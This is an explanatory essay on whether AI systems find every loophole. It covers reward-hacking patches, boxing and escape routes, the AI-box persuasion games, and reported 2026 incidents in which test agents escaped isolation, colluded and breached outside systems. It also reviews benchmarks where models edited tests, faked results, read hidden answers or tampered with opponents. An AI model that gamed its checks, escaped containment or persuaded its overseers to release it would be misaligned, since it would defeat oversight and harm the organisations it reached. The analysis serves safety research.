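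Such limits can be combined. The AI might have to finish within a year, spend less than $10,000 and cause no human deaths. Someone may still find a loophole. For instance, the AI could raise its chance of making a million paperclips from 99% to 99.9% by preventing anyone from shutting it down. The critics answer that each new loophole should be harder to carry out than the last, until no AI that people are likely to build soon could exploit it.

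This is a good reply to the claim that constraints never help against long and difficult plans. It helps much less with the complaints system, because asking customers to wait eight days is no harder than using dead addresses. Limiting the system's goal, so that it got no credit above 60, would make honest answers and all ten loopholes worth the same. The AI would then gain nothing by cheating instead of answering honestly, but it might still cheat because that took less effort.

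Constraints can also make an AI less useful. An AI that is only allowed to consider the next minute won't be much good at long-term planning, and competition may push developers towards a less restricted one. How much usefulness is lost depends on the task. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly affect a paperclip company, but it would remove nearly all of what the AI could gain by taking over the world.

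### What do models do after a patch?

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), reports of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in a way its designers didn't want, should state whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. Researchers who have checked this got different results, partly because some tested finished models and others kept training them.

Patching can work well for finished models. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that involve using software tools. A set of security measures for the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of successful tasks hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Better protection of the evaluation process alone cut exploits by 41.5%, and limiting access to files alone cut them by 36.9%.

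Each measure would have achieved little by itself if the agents had moved to the next loophole. Many evidently went back to honest work or failed the task, whereas the AI with ten loopholes kept cheating until the last one was gone. This is evidence that these agents don't find and use every loophole available to them. It doesn't show what would happen if developers kept training them in the more secure environment, where the rare remaining exploits would still earn rewards.

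A coding task can have several loopholes that lead to the same solution. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained and tested agents that repair software, found that models were looking up existing solutions. One retrieved the official repair with a command that displays a project's past and future changes. Another copied the finished code from a build folder, and a third recovered it from a parallel source directory. These cases came from different environments, so they don't show one model trying new routes as old ones closed. But a rule against reading the project's history would have left the other two routes open. *Maco-RL* removed the revealing history, build files, installed copies and parallel directories, and protected the test files from changes. Deleting a copy of the solution is better than forbidding one way to reach it, because deletion blocks every route to that copy.

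Each patch also has to be checked. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a new test as a repair only if the correct solution passes it and the known exploit fails it. The first condition guards against patches that penalize honest work. A test can meet both conditions and still accept other wrong solutions.

Some developers therefore look for loopholes before a model finds them in training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent assigned to cheat. It tried known exploits in each training environment and looked for new ones. It found many that the team had never seen in training and that the team's clean-up procedures had missed. The team repeated the process until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. How reassuring this is depends on how good the agent was at finding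 exploits, since a better one might have found more.

Two separate searches would give a rough estimate of how many loopholes have not been found. If one searcher finds 8 loopholes, another finds 10 and they have 5 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 8 × 10 / 5, or 16. Together they have found 13, so about 3 remain. This assumes that all loopholes are equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. If both searchers miss the same difficult ones, as is likely with two similar models, the estimate is too low.

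*StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online business for AI agents to run, comes close to applying the assumption directly. Its developers wanted an environment that no optimizer could profit from exploiting, rather than one that no current model exploits. They examined 756 trial runs and searched the code for exploits. They closed each exploit they found, wrote a test to keep it closed, and added the exploit to a strategy that tries every known one. After the repairs, this strategy scored 0.04 on average, while honest trading strategies scored between 0.46 and 0.76. The result shows that the known exploits are no longer profitable, but it doesn't show that the developers found every exploit.

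A patch can also create loopholes. Around 1981, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules in 1982 to slow these swaps. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

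Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to Arbital's story in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They kept training a model as they patched its exploits. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The model was given the rules, the scoring method and the patches so far, and wrote plans for doing well, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a patch against it and continued training, with no reward for plans that broke a patch.

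The process didn't stabilise. New patches redirected the search towards subtler loopholes, and patches written by language models often closed a shallow version of an exploit but left the underlying weakness. Learning from rewards mattered more than reading the patches. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, compared with 43% for an untrained copy that saw a growing list of patches and 54% for an untrained copy that made all its attempts without any patches.

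This supports the prediction that patching loopholes leads an optimizer to new ones, but the set-up encouraged that result. Liu and colleagues gave a plan an extra half point, on a scale that went up to 2, for beating the best score so far. Because the old exploits were forbidden, finding a new loophole was a natural way to earn the extra half point. The outcomes were also simulated, although human reviewers accepted about 90% of a sample of the simulation's interpretations of the model's plans.

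Closing a loophole after training may leave a model with no honest strategy. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems that came with leaked answers. The model learned to copy the answers, and it failed when the researchers removed or changed them. In the example with ten loopholes, the AI could always return to honest work worth 60, but an AI that has cheated throughout its training may never have learned to do that work.

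*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a more hopeful case. Models had to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression that reached a target, but they could also rewrite the program that checked their answers. The researchers trained two models with a note in the prompt that explained how to rewrite the checker, and both used this loophole almost 100% of the time. When the researchers later removed the note, the models almost entirely stopped cheating, perhaps because they had learned to cheat only when the prompt described it as an option. Training had rewarded the loophole without giving them a general preference for it. A deployed model might start cheating again if somebody gave it a similar note.

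### Listing what is allowed

As an alternative to patching, Arbital repeats its advice from the Omni Test to list what an AI may do instead of what it may not do. The AI would use only strategies and pursue only goals from narrow categories that people had approved.

An incomplete list of forbidden strategies can lead to harm, while an incomplete list of permitted strategies makes the AI less useful. Suppose a domain has 950 harmless strategies and 50 harmful ones, of which the designers know 40. If they forbid those 40, the AI can still use the other 10 harmful ones. If they instead permit only 200 strategies that they have correctly identified as harmless, the AI can't use any harmful ones, but it also loses 750 harmless ones.

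A list of permitted actions is unsafe if any entry allows something harmful. "Write a reply to the customer" sounds harmless, but it allows the AI to ask the customer to wait eight days. Approved templates would prevent this, but the AI would lose most of its ability to help people with unusual complaints. Harmless actions may also combine into harmful plans. Ten permitted actions can form 100,000 sequences of five, and nobody who approves the ten actions has checked every sequence.

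*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a mathematical limit as well. It considers an AI that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides which of them may run. A program must never open a certain safe, must not reveal a secret and must eventually answer its user. These rules are short, but applying them means working out everything a program might ever do. The paper proves that any finite set of rules for certifying programs leaves out some that are safe. A gatekeeper can still keep out every unsafe program by admitting only those it can certify, as long as its developers accept that it will turn away some safe ones. The theorem doesn't establish how useful those would have been. A company that wants routine replies to complaints may lose little, whereas one that wants an AI to discover methods nobody has thought of may lose most of what it hoped for.

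## What does the assumption imply for keeping an AI isolated?

Designers can try to cut an AI off from everything it might harm, instead of judging each program or action. Boxing means isolating an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few chosen channels. To box the complaints system, the engineer might run it on a computer with no network connection, copy the day's complaints onto it each morning and have a clerk carry the answers away. The AI could no longer edit a customer's address, because the customer records would be on another machine.

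In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classes boxing, or isolating an AI, as capability control, which limits what the AI can do. He contrasts this with motivation selection, which shapes the AI's goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his classification, in which capability control also includes running the AI on inferior hardware and setting triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous.

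### The openings in a box

A boxed AI is useless unless at least one channel carries its answers to people. If the boxed complaints system ends every answer with "please wait eight days before replying", the clerk will pass that sentence on to the customers and the score will rise. Boxing doesn't stop a loophole that uses the intended channel, so the company would still have to fix the flaw in the score.

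The AI could also escape because its operators can change the box. The clerk may get tired of the daily walk and plug in a network cable, or the AI may persuade somebody to do it.

The hardware can also provide channels that nobody intended. Circuits can give off radio signals, and the time a computer takes to answer can carry information. But few physical effects are useful to an AI. For example, throwing a pebble on Earth changes the Moon's motion very slightly through gravity, but nobody could steer the Moon that way.

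### A box is no safer than its weakest known route

Suppose that the AI wants to get out and that its designers have listed the possible routes. For each route i, let fᵢ be the probability that the AI finds it, and wᵢ the probability that it works if the AI tries it. An AI that finds a route will use it or something at least as likely to work, so for every route on the list

P(escape) ≥ fᵢ × wᵢ.

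Planning on the assumption means setting every fᵢ to 1, which gives

P(escape) ≥ max(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ).

Suppose that persuading the clerk would work 20% of the time, a software flaw 1% and a hardware trick 0.1%. A designer who thinks the AI has only a 10% chance of coming up with the idea of persuading the clerk would estimate a 2% chance of escape by that route. Under the assumption, the AI is certain to think of it, so the chance of escape is at least 20%. If the AI could try all three routes, and their chances of success were independent, its total chance of escape would be 20.9%. Making the hardware trick a tenth as likely to work would lower this to 20.8%, while halving the chance that the clerk gives in would lower it to 11.0%.

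Deleting every document that mentions the computer's network card is an attempt to lower f, while removing the card lowers w. Isolation is compatible with the assumption when it removes escape routes rather than hiding them from the AI.

But the list contains only the routes that people have thought of, and a missing route can only raise the chance of escape, by an amount nobody can calculate. The critique is therefore strongest against a box with a known weak route. If designers have removed every route they know, the formula gives a lower bound close to zero, and the case against the box depends on how likely they are to have overlooked something.

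### The AI-box experiments

People who propose keeping an AI in a box often accept that cables and circuits need care but deny that conversation alone could make a determined person open the box. In 2002, Yudkowsky set out to test this claim. He asked what he would do if he were locked in a secure server and refused to give up, rather than picturing a helpless AI.

Yudkowsky played the AI in a private text chat, and someone who was sure they could refuse to release it played the gatekeeper. They had to talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released the AI.

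The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for future games, and he says he had already followed the rules for the AI player. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it doesn't count if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing the words or persuades the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

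Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, which brought his total to three wins in five games. The later opponents seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, so the two sets of games may not be comparable.

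Others have had mixed results too. Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

If a person can talk a gatekeeper into letting an AI out of its box, then persuasion is a strategy that humans can find, and anyone planning under this assumption must expect a superhuman AI to find it or something better. One genuine win in the AI-box experiments, in which Yudkowsky played the AI, would be enough to show that a person can do this. His losses show that persuasion didn't work reliably for him, but a more persuasive AI could succeed more often.

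It is hard to know how the AI players won, because neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky made this rule because he expects people who read a winning argument to say that it wouldn't have convinced them. His concern is reasonable, since a reader who knows which argument is coming isn't in the gatekeeper's position. But without the transcripts, nobody can use the arguments to train operators, or tell whether they would have worked on a real gatekeeper guarding a dangerous machine or only on someone who knew that the penalty for losing was $10. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

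The game also differs from a real box in ways that help each side. It helps the gatekeeper because a real AI would have far longer than two hours, might be much more persuasive than any person, and could use the tricks that the rules exclude. It helps the AI player because the rules forbid the gatekeeper to stop listening or consult friends, and because the AI player decides the result if the gatekeeper tests a cancer cure that the AI has offered. A real laboratory could let its operators end any conversation and have outsiders test any cure.

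The operators of an isolated AI could also require several people to agree before anyone releases it. Suppose that the AI has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers. If it needs all three, its chance of release is 0.8%. If any one of them can release it alone, its chance is 48.8%. Adding gatekeepers can therefore make the isolation much safer or much weaker. The 0.8% is too low if one argument would work on all three, or if the first person to give in helps to persuade the others.

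### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how to confine an oracle, an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. Those answers are the only intended channel out of the box. The paper considers physical security, the risk that an oracle might manipulate the people who consult it, and which questions would be safe to ask. It also discusses utility indifference, which means designing an AI's preferences so that it gains nothing by influencing some event, such as its own shutdown. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

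Even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world when people act on its answers. It might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, or give advice that eventually leads somebody to release it. A planner can't list everything a long answer might do, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10^1477 possible answers of 1,000 characters.

An oracle that must choose from ten answers written in advance is much easier to check. People can work out what they would do after each answer and remove any that would lead to unacceptable results. This kind of isolation narrows a rich domain until designers can list the options. The oracle can still pick the worst answer on the list, and, as with permitted actions, answers that are harmless on their own may combine into a harmful sequence.

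The standard example of a very narrow oracle is one that looks for mathematical proofs. It passes each proof to a small separate program, which checks every step and tells people only whether the statement has a proof. If the checker is correct, the oracle can't get a false theorem accepted, however clever it is. It can still partly choose which theorems people learn by withholding proofs, and it can exploit any bug in the checker. But a short program that does one well-understood job is much easier to examine than an essay by a superhuman AI. The limitation is that this oracle can't write to customers or plan a response to an epidemic.

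Designers can also remove an oracle's reason for manipulating its readers. Suppose that a company asks an oracle how many complaints it will receive next month. On a random 1% of occasions nobody reads the forecast, and a machine later scores it against the true number. On the other 99% people read it, and the oracle scores zero whatever happens. The expected score of a forecast x is then

E[score | x] = 0.01 × E[accuracy of x | nobody reads x].

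Readers' reactions don't affect this sum, so the oracle can't raise its score by forecasting many complaints and frightening customers into making them. The method suits questions that people can check later without having read the answer, which excludes most requests for advice. It also relies on training to produce an AI that pursues only this score.

### A theorem about containing every program

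Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

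Suppose that somebody has written a checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm humans when given input D. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that does two things:

1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, harm humans.

This new program is harmful exactly when T stops. Applying Harm to it would therefore determine whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

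*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. Watching the program could not prove that it is safe, however long the safe stayed closed, although seeing the safe open would prove that it is unsafe.

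The theorem has little bearing on any particular box, because it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints zero and stops is harmless. The definition of containment is also very demanding, because a control strategy fails if it ever stops a harmless program. A box that blocks everything it can't check would therefore not count as containment, although it would protect people.

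The proof also requires the machine's language to include an operation that harms humans. If designers have removed every such operation, the new program has no second step. Its first step is harmless only because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, a Turing machine (the abstract computer in Turing's proof) is isolated from the external world. Their argument against containment thus assumes that isolation makes some computations harmless.

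The result also doesn't depend on intelligence, since it applies to quite small programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. They also consider restricted, checkable programs useless as a substitute, because people want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which require general programs and information about the whole world. The theorem doesn't prove that a restricted AI would be useless for such problems.

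*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, but engineers can build one from parts already proved safe. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always finishes. Its designers could in principle test every input, though there are about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs of just 300 bits. A method that needs less computation is to pass each output to a judge, a program that accepts or rejects it, and to replace rejected outputs with a harmless stock answer.

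Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge, which for the complaints system would have to recognise tricks the engineer hadn't anticipated. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when developers run a network in a loop, as they do to make an agent, because the judge has approved individual outputs, not the whole sequence. They recommend that such a system always stop after a limited number of steps.

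*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes simulations with 2.2 million random programs, which showed that the programs a gatekeeper can't judge are specially constructed ones, not typical ones. This is reassuring for someone who screens ordinary software, but less so when an AI wants to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper. People already know how to construct programs that the gatekeeper can't judge, so a planner should expect the AI to know too.

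### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped environments meant to keep them off the internet. They reached parts of OpenAI's own research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The agents were copies of the models working on separate tasks, and OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster.

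OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments exchanged messages without permission between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. So the barriers between the agents failed, as well as the barrier to the internet.

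These events support the claim that designers' lists of routes are incomplete. OpenAI noticed a problem in early July, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had internet access again by other means. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

Isolation also depended on the people overseeing the AI. An OpenAI team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the problem in July hadn't recognized its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A plan that depends on operators noticing an escape attempt has to allow for such lapses, even if the AI does nothing to cause them.

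The evidence is weaker for the full assumption, that an AI finds every strategy people can find. The investigators were not asked to judge the safeguards, so their figures don't show how hard the environments were to leave or how human experts would have done. Agents can also evidently be good enough to escape an isolated environment while making a large mistake about whether they need to. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many had worked out from published material that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's own version made no such check, so this effort gained them nothing.

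Anthropic's cases are different because the models were not fully isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) discloses three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside company's environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of a different organisation. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" had given the models internet access. The models didn't have to defeat a working barrier to get online, so these incidents provide little evidence of how well AI can escape from a properly isolated system.

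Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but to estimate the probability that a model will leave when it can, we would need to know how many of the runs had an open connection. If only 30 did, the models would have broken into an outside system in a tenth of the runs where they could.

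A configuration error is also an escape route that any security engineer would list in advance. If 1% of a company's test environments have an open connection by mistake, at most 99% of them can contain an AI that uses every opening, however good the design is. OpenAI's environments were virtual computers in the cloud, where isolation depends on software and settings that people can get wrong. A computer without network hardware would be less exposed to such mistakes, but much less convenient for running thousands of tests.

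OpenAI says it is now building more isolated environments, restricting internet access further, setting stricter requirements for its models' alignment, and using more computing power to monitor their reasoning. This combination fits the advice to treat isolation as a second line of defence, the first being an AI that doesn't want to escape. The July tests relied much more on isolation, since they gave agents with reduced safeguards hacking tasks that some of the agents couldn't solve honestly, and left the environment to contain whatever they tried next.

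## Which loopholes do trained models find in their own tasks?

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how to trick a scorer, which is a form of reward hacking. Models also reward hack in routine coding and data tasks, where researchers can count how often it happens. In a few experiments, researchers also know which loopholes were available, so they can see how many the models didn't use.

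### How a model comes across a loophole

The complaints system could arrive at the dead addresses by trial and error in training, without having to work out why the trick succeeds.

A model could also remember a way to cheat tests that people have described in forums or research papers, and may try it when a task looks similar. This matters a great deal for the assumption that a superhuman AI finds every strategy humans can find, because somebody may already have written down any loophole that people can identify.

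A system can also find a loophole during the task by examining how the scorer works. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had to train a small classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the program that checks submissions and inferred that it never loads the classifier. It then submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed every automatic check, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it. In another run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It listed the contents of the task folder, noticed a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers in two steps.

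### Loopholes that designers overlooked

In June 2025, METR researchers reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that o3 had cheated in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, according to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). One trick was to replace the function that tells the time, so that the scorer measured the wrong thing.

A year later, METR expected models to cheat, but cheating still spoiled its main measurement of a new model, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the attempts it had identified as cheating.

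| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts also left it with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have cheated on every attempt METR recorded for those tasks. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

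METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. It thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. It adds that if later models appear to cheat much less, that may be because they have learned to avoid detection.

Reinforcement learning seems to make reward hacking more common. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 and found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and original training data as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly on examples rather than with reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6%. Other differences in their later training may explain part of the gap, but OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to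 11.8% for o3. The Claude models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't always lead to cheating.

### How many of the available exploits do models use?

These rates don't measure how many loopholes the models missed, because nobody had a complete list. Researchers can get closer to an answer by using tasks that they know contain an exploit.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two sets of programming tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, a test might require a program to report that 7 isn't a prime number. A program that follows the instructions fails, so a model can pass only by cheating. In the set based on repairing real software, the models could edit the test files, although the instructions forbade it, so every task had at least one exploit.

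OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated successfully in 76% of the software repair tasks when one test was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated in 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong test.

The models cheated in four ways: they edited the tests, redefined the "equals" operator so that every comparison came out true, counted how often a function had run so that it could give different answers to the same question, or recognised a test's input and returned the output that would pass. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of the cases where they cheated. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. We can't tell whether these models had overlooked the other methods, since a model that can edit the tests doesn't need them.

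Roth and colleagues planted exploits in 21 text-based games and gave the models access to simulated files. Some games had a file containing the solution. Others had a bug in their code, and the model could read that code. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret five-letter word. The altered code filled in any shorter guess with letters from the secret word, so a player who typed a single letter could learn the other four. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert messages into what the opponent saw. Each trial was three games in a row, and the model remembered the earlier ones. The table gives the share of trials in which the 12 models used each kind of exploit.

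| Planted exploit | Average | Lowest rate for any model | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution file | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Inserting messages to the opponent | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

How often a model uses one exploit is a poor predictor of how often it uses another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less than any other model but was the most likely to tamper with its opponent's messages.

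These exploits were much easier to find than most of the loopholes that worry safety researchers, but models didn't use them in most trials. The models may have found the exploits without using them, so this isn't strong evidence against the assumption.

### Did the model miss the exploit or decline it?

An experiment that counts exploits measures only the product of q, the probability that the AI finds a loophole, and a, the probability that it uses a loophole it has found. A rate of 17% could come from a model that always finds the loophole but usually declines to use it, or from one that rarely finds it but always uses it. At that rate, neither q nor a can be lower than 17%.

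One way to separate finding an exploit from using it is to keep the exploit the same and change the model's reasons for using it. Zhong and colleagues did this with the short puzzles, using contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt asked it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. The puzzles and their exploits were the same, so GPT-5 could clearly find exploits that it didn't use, and the 1% rate greatly understates what it could find.

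The stricter prompt was less effective elsewhere. With it, o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles, and GPT-5's cheating rate on the software tasks fell only from 66% to 54%. Letting the models report a faulty task and stop worked better on the software tasks, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it found an exploit and declined it. In one example from Roth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the Wordle bug and ruled it out because it broke the rules. The model then began to investigate where the game stored the secret word, which would have been cheating too. In another run, it decided to use the bug. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention an exploit, the model may still have found it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 28% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning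 came without explicit justification.

The same benchmark includes harder versions of its tasks, with the same exploits available. All 13 models cheated more on these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8%, GPT-4o from 0.9% to 4.1% and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The benchmark paper attributes this to cheating becoming more attractive when honest work gets harder, which would mean a higher a. But harder tasks also take longer, so a model has more chances to come across an exploit, which would mean a higher q. A typical honest solution took 12 steps in the standard version and 23 in the harder one. If every step had the same chance of leading to an exploit, o3's rate would have risen to about 21%, slightly above its actual rate, and GPT-4o's to only about 1.7%. Longer runs could therefore account for the whole increase for o3 but only about a quarter of it for GPT-4o. These estimates are rough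 because the exploit counts were small.

Another way to separate q from a is to make an exploit harder to find. Roth and colleagues set six levels of difficulty for finding the Wordle solution file and ran each model 30 times at each level. At the easiest level, the prompt included the file's location, and Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time. At the next level, the file was in the models' starting folder, where a single command would have listed it, but neither model ever opened it. They behaved as if they were willing to cheat but hadn't looked for the file.

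Another possible explanation is that a prompt that gives a file's location may sound like permission to use it. The results for the other three models in this experiment, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are more convincing. No prompt beyond the easiest level mentioned the file, yet their use of it kept falling as the researchers hid it among more folders and finally encrypted it. These models evidently miss some exploits that they would have used if they had found them.

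Models that miss an exploit at first may still find it if they have longer to look. When the same three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed much of this cheating.

### A strategy that never occurs in training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, so it can't reward a good strategy that the model never tries. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

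If each training attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of using the dead-address trick, there is about a 90% chance that the trick never turns up in 100,000 independent attempts. Training would then probably do nothing to encourage the trick, however well it scores. If the chance is one in a thousand, the trick will turn up about 100 times.

A typical training method makes an attempt more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average score. If h is the trick's score and m the average, the average push towards the trick per attempt is roughly

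p × (h − m).

With h at 95 and m at 70, the push is 0.025 when p is 0.001 and about 0.25 when p is 0.01, so each increase in p speeds up the next. A loophole can stay rare for most of a training run and then become the model's main strategy. A developer who checks only the early results may conclude that the model doesn't cheat.

Loopholes with several steps are much harder to find by trial and error. If a trick needs five unusual actions, each with a one in ten chance, and earns no reward until all five are in place, the chance of finding it in one attempt is one in 100,000. A person who understands the goal can plan all five actions, and so can a model that reasons about the scorer. This is one reason why estimates based on trial and error alone may understate what a capable model will find.

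### Models that get a hint

Researchers who want to study the effects of cheating can avoid the exploration problem by telling a model what the exploits are. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to behave badly in other ways. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), their models didn't have to discover the exploits unaided, because the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, included hints about them.

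Jose and Stastny did the same when they replicated the study with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions were of little use. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training. In other runs it never learned to cheat, even with the hints. All the runs used the same model and problems, so chance differences in what the model tried early on may have decided whether it learned to cheat.

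The researchers then trained a copy of the model on roughly 56,000 artificial documents about reward hacking before giving it the same problems. This copy learned to cheat faster and more reliably. Nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. The documents explained the exploits and presented them as acceptable, so they could have raised both q and a. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

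Experiments with hints are therefore weak evidence that a model finds loopholes on its own. *Countdown-Code* has the same limitation, because its prompt explained how to rewrite the checker. But the engineer could realistically give the complaints system a hint too, for example by describing the dead addresses in a bug report that the system can read.

### Does reinforcement learning add strategies?

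If reinforcement learning depends on what a model already does, it may only make existing strategies more common, without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by comparing models before and after such training. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem, the expected value of pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for repeated chances to find a loophole, except that p is now the chance of solving the problem on each attempt. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary success rate, while pass@k for a large k shows which problems it can solve at all.

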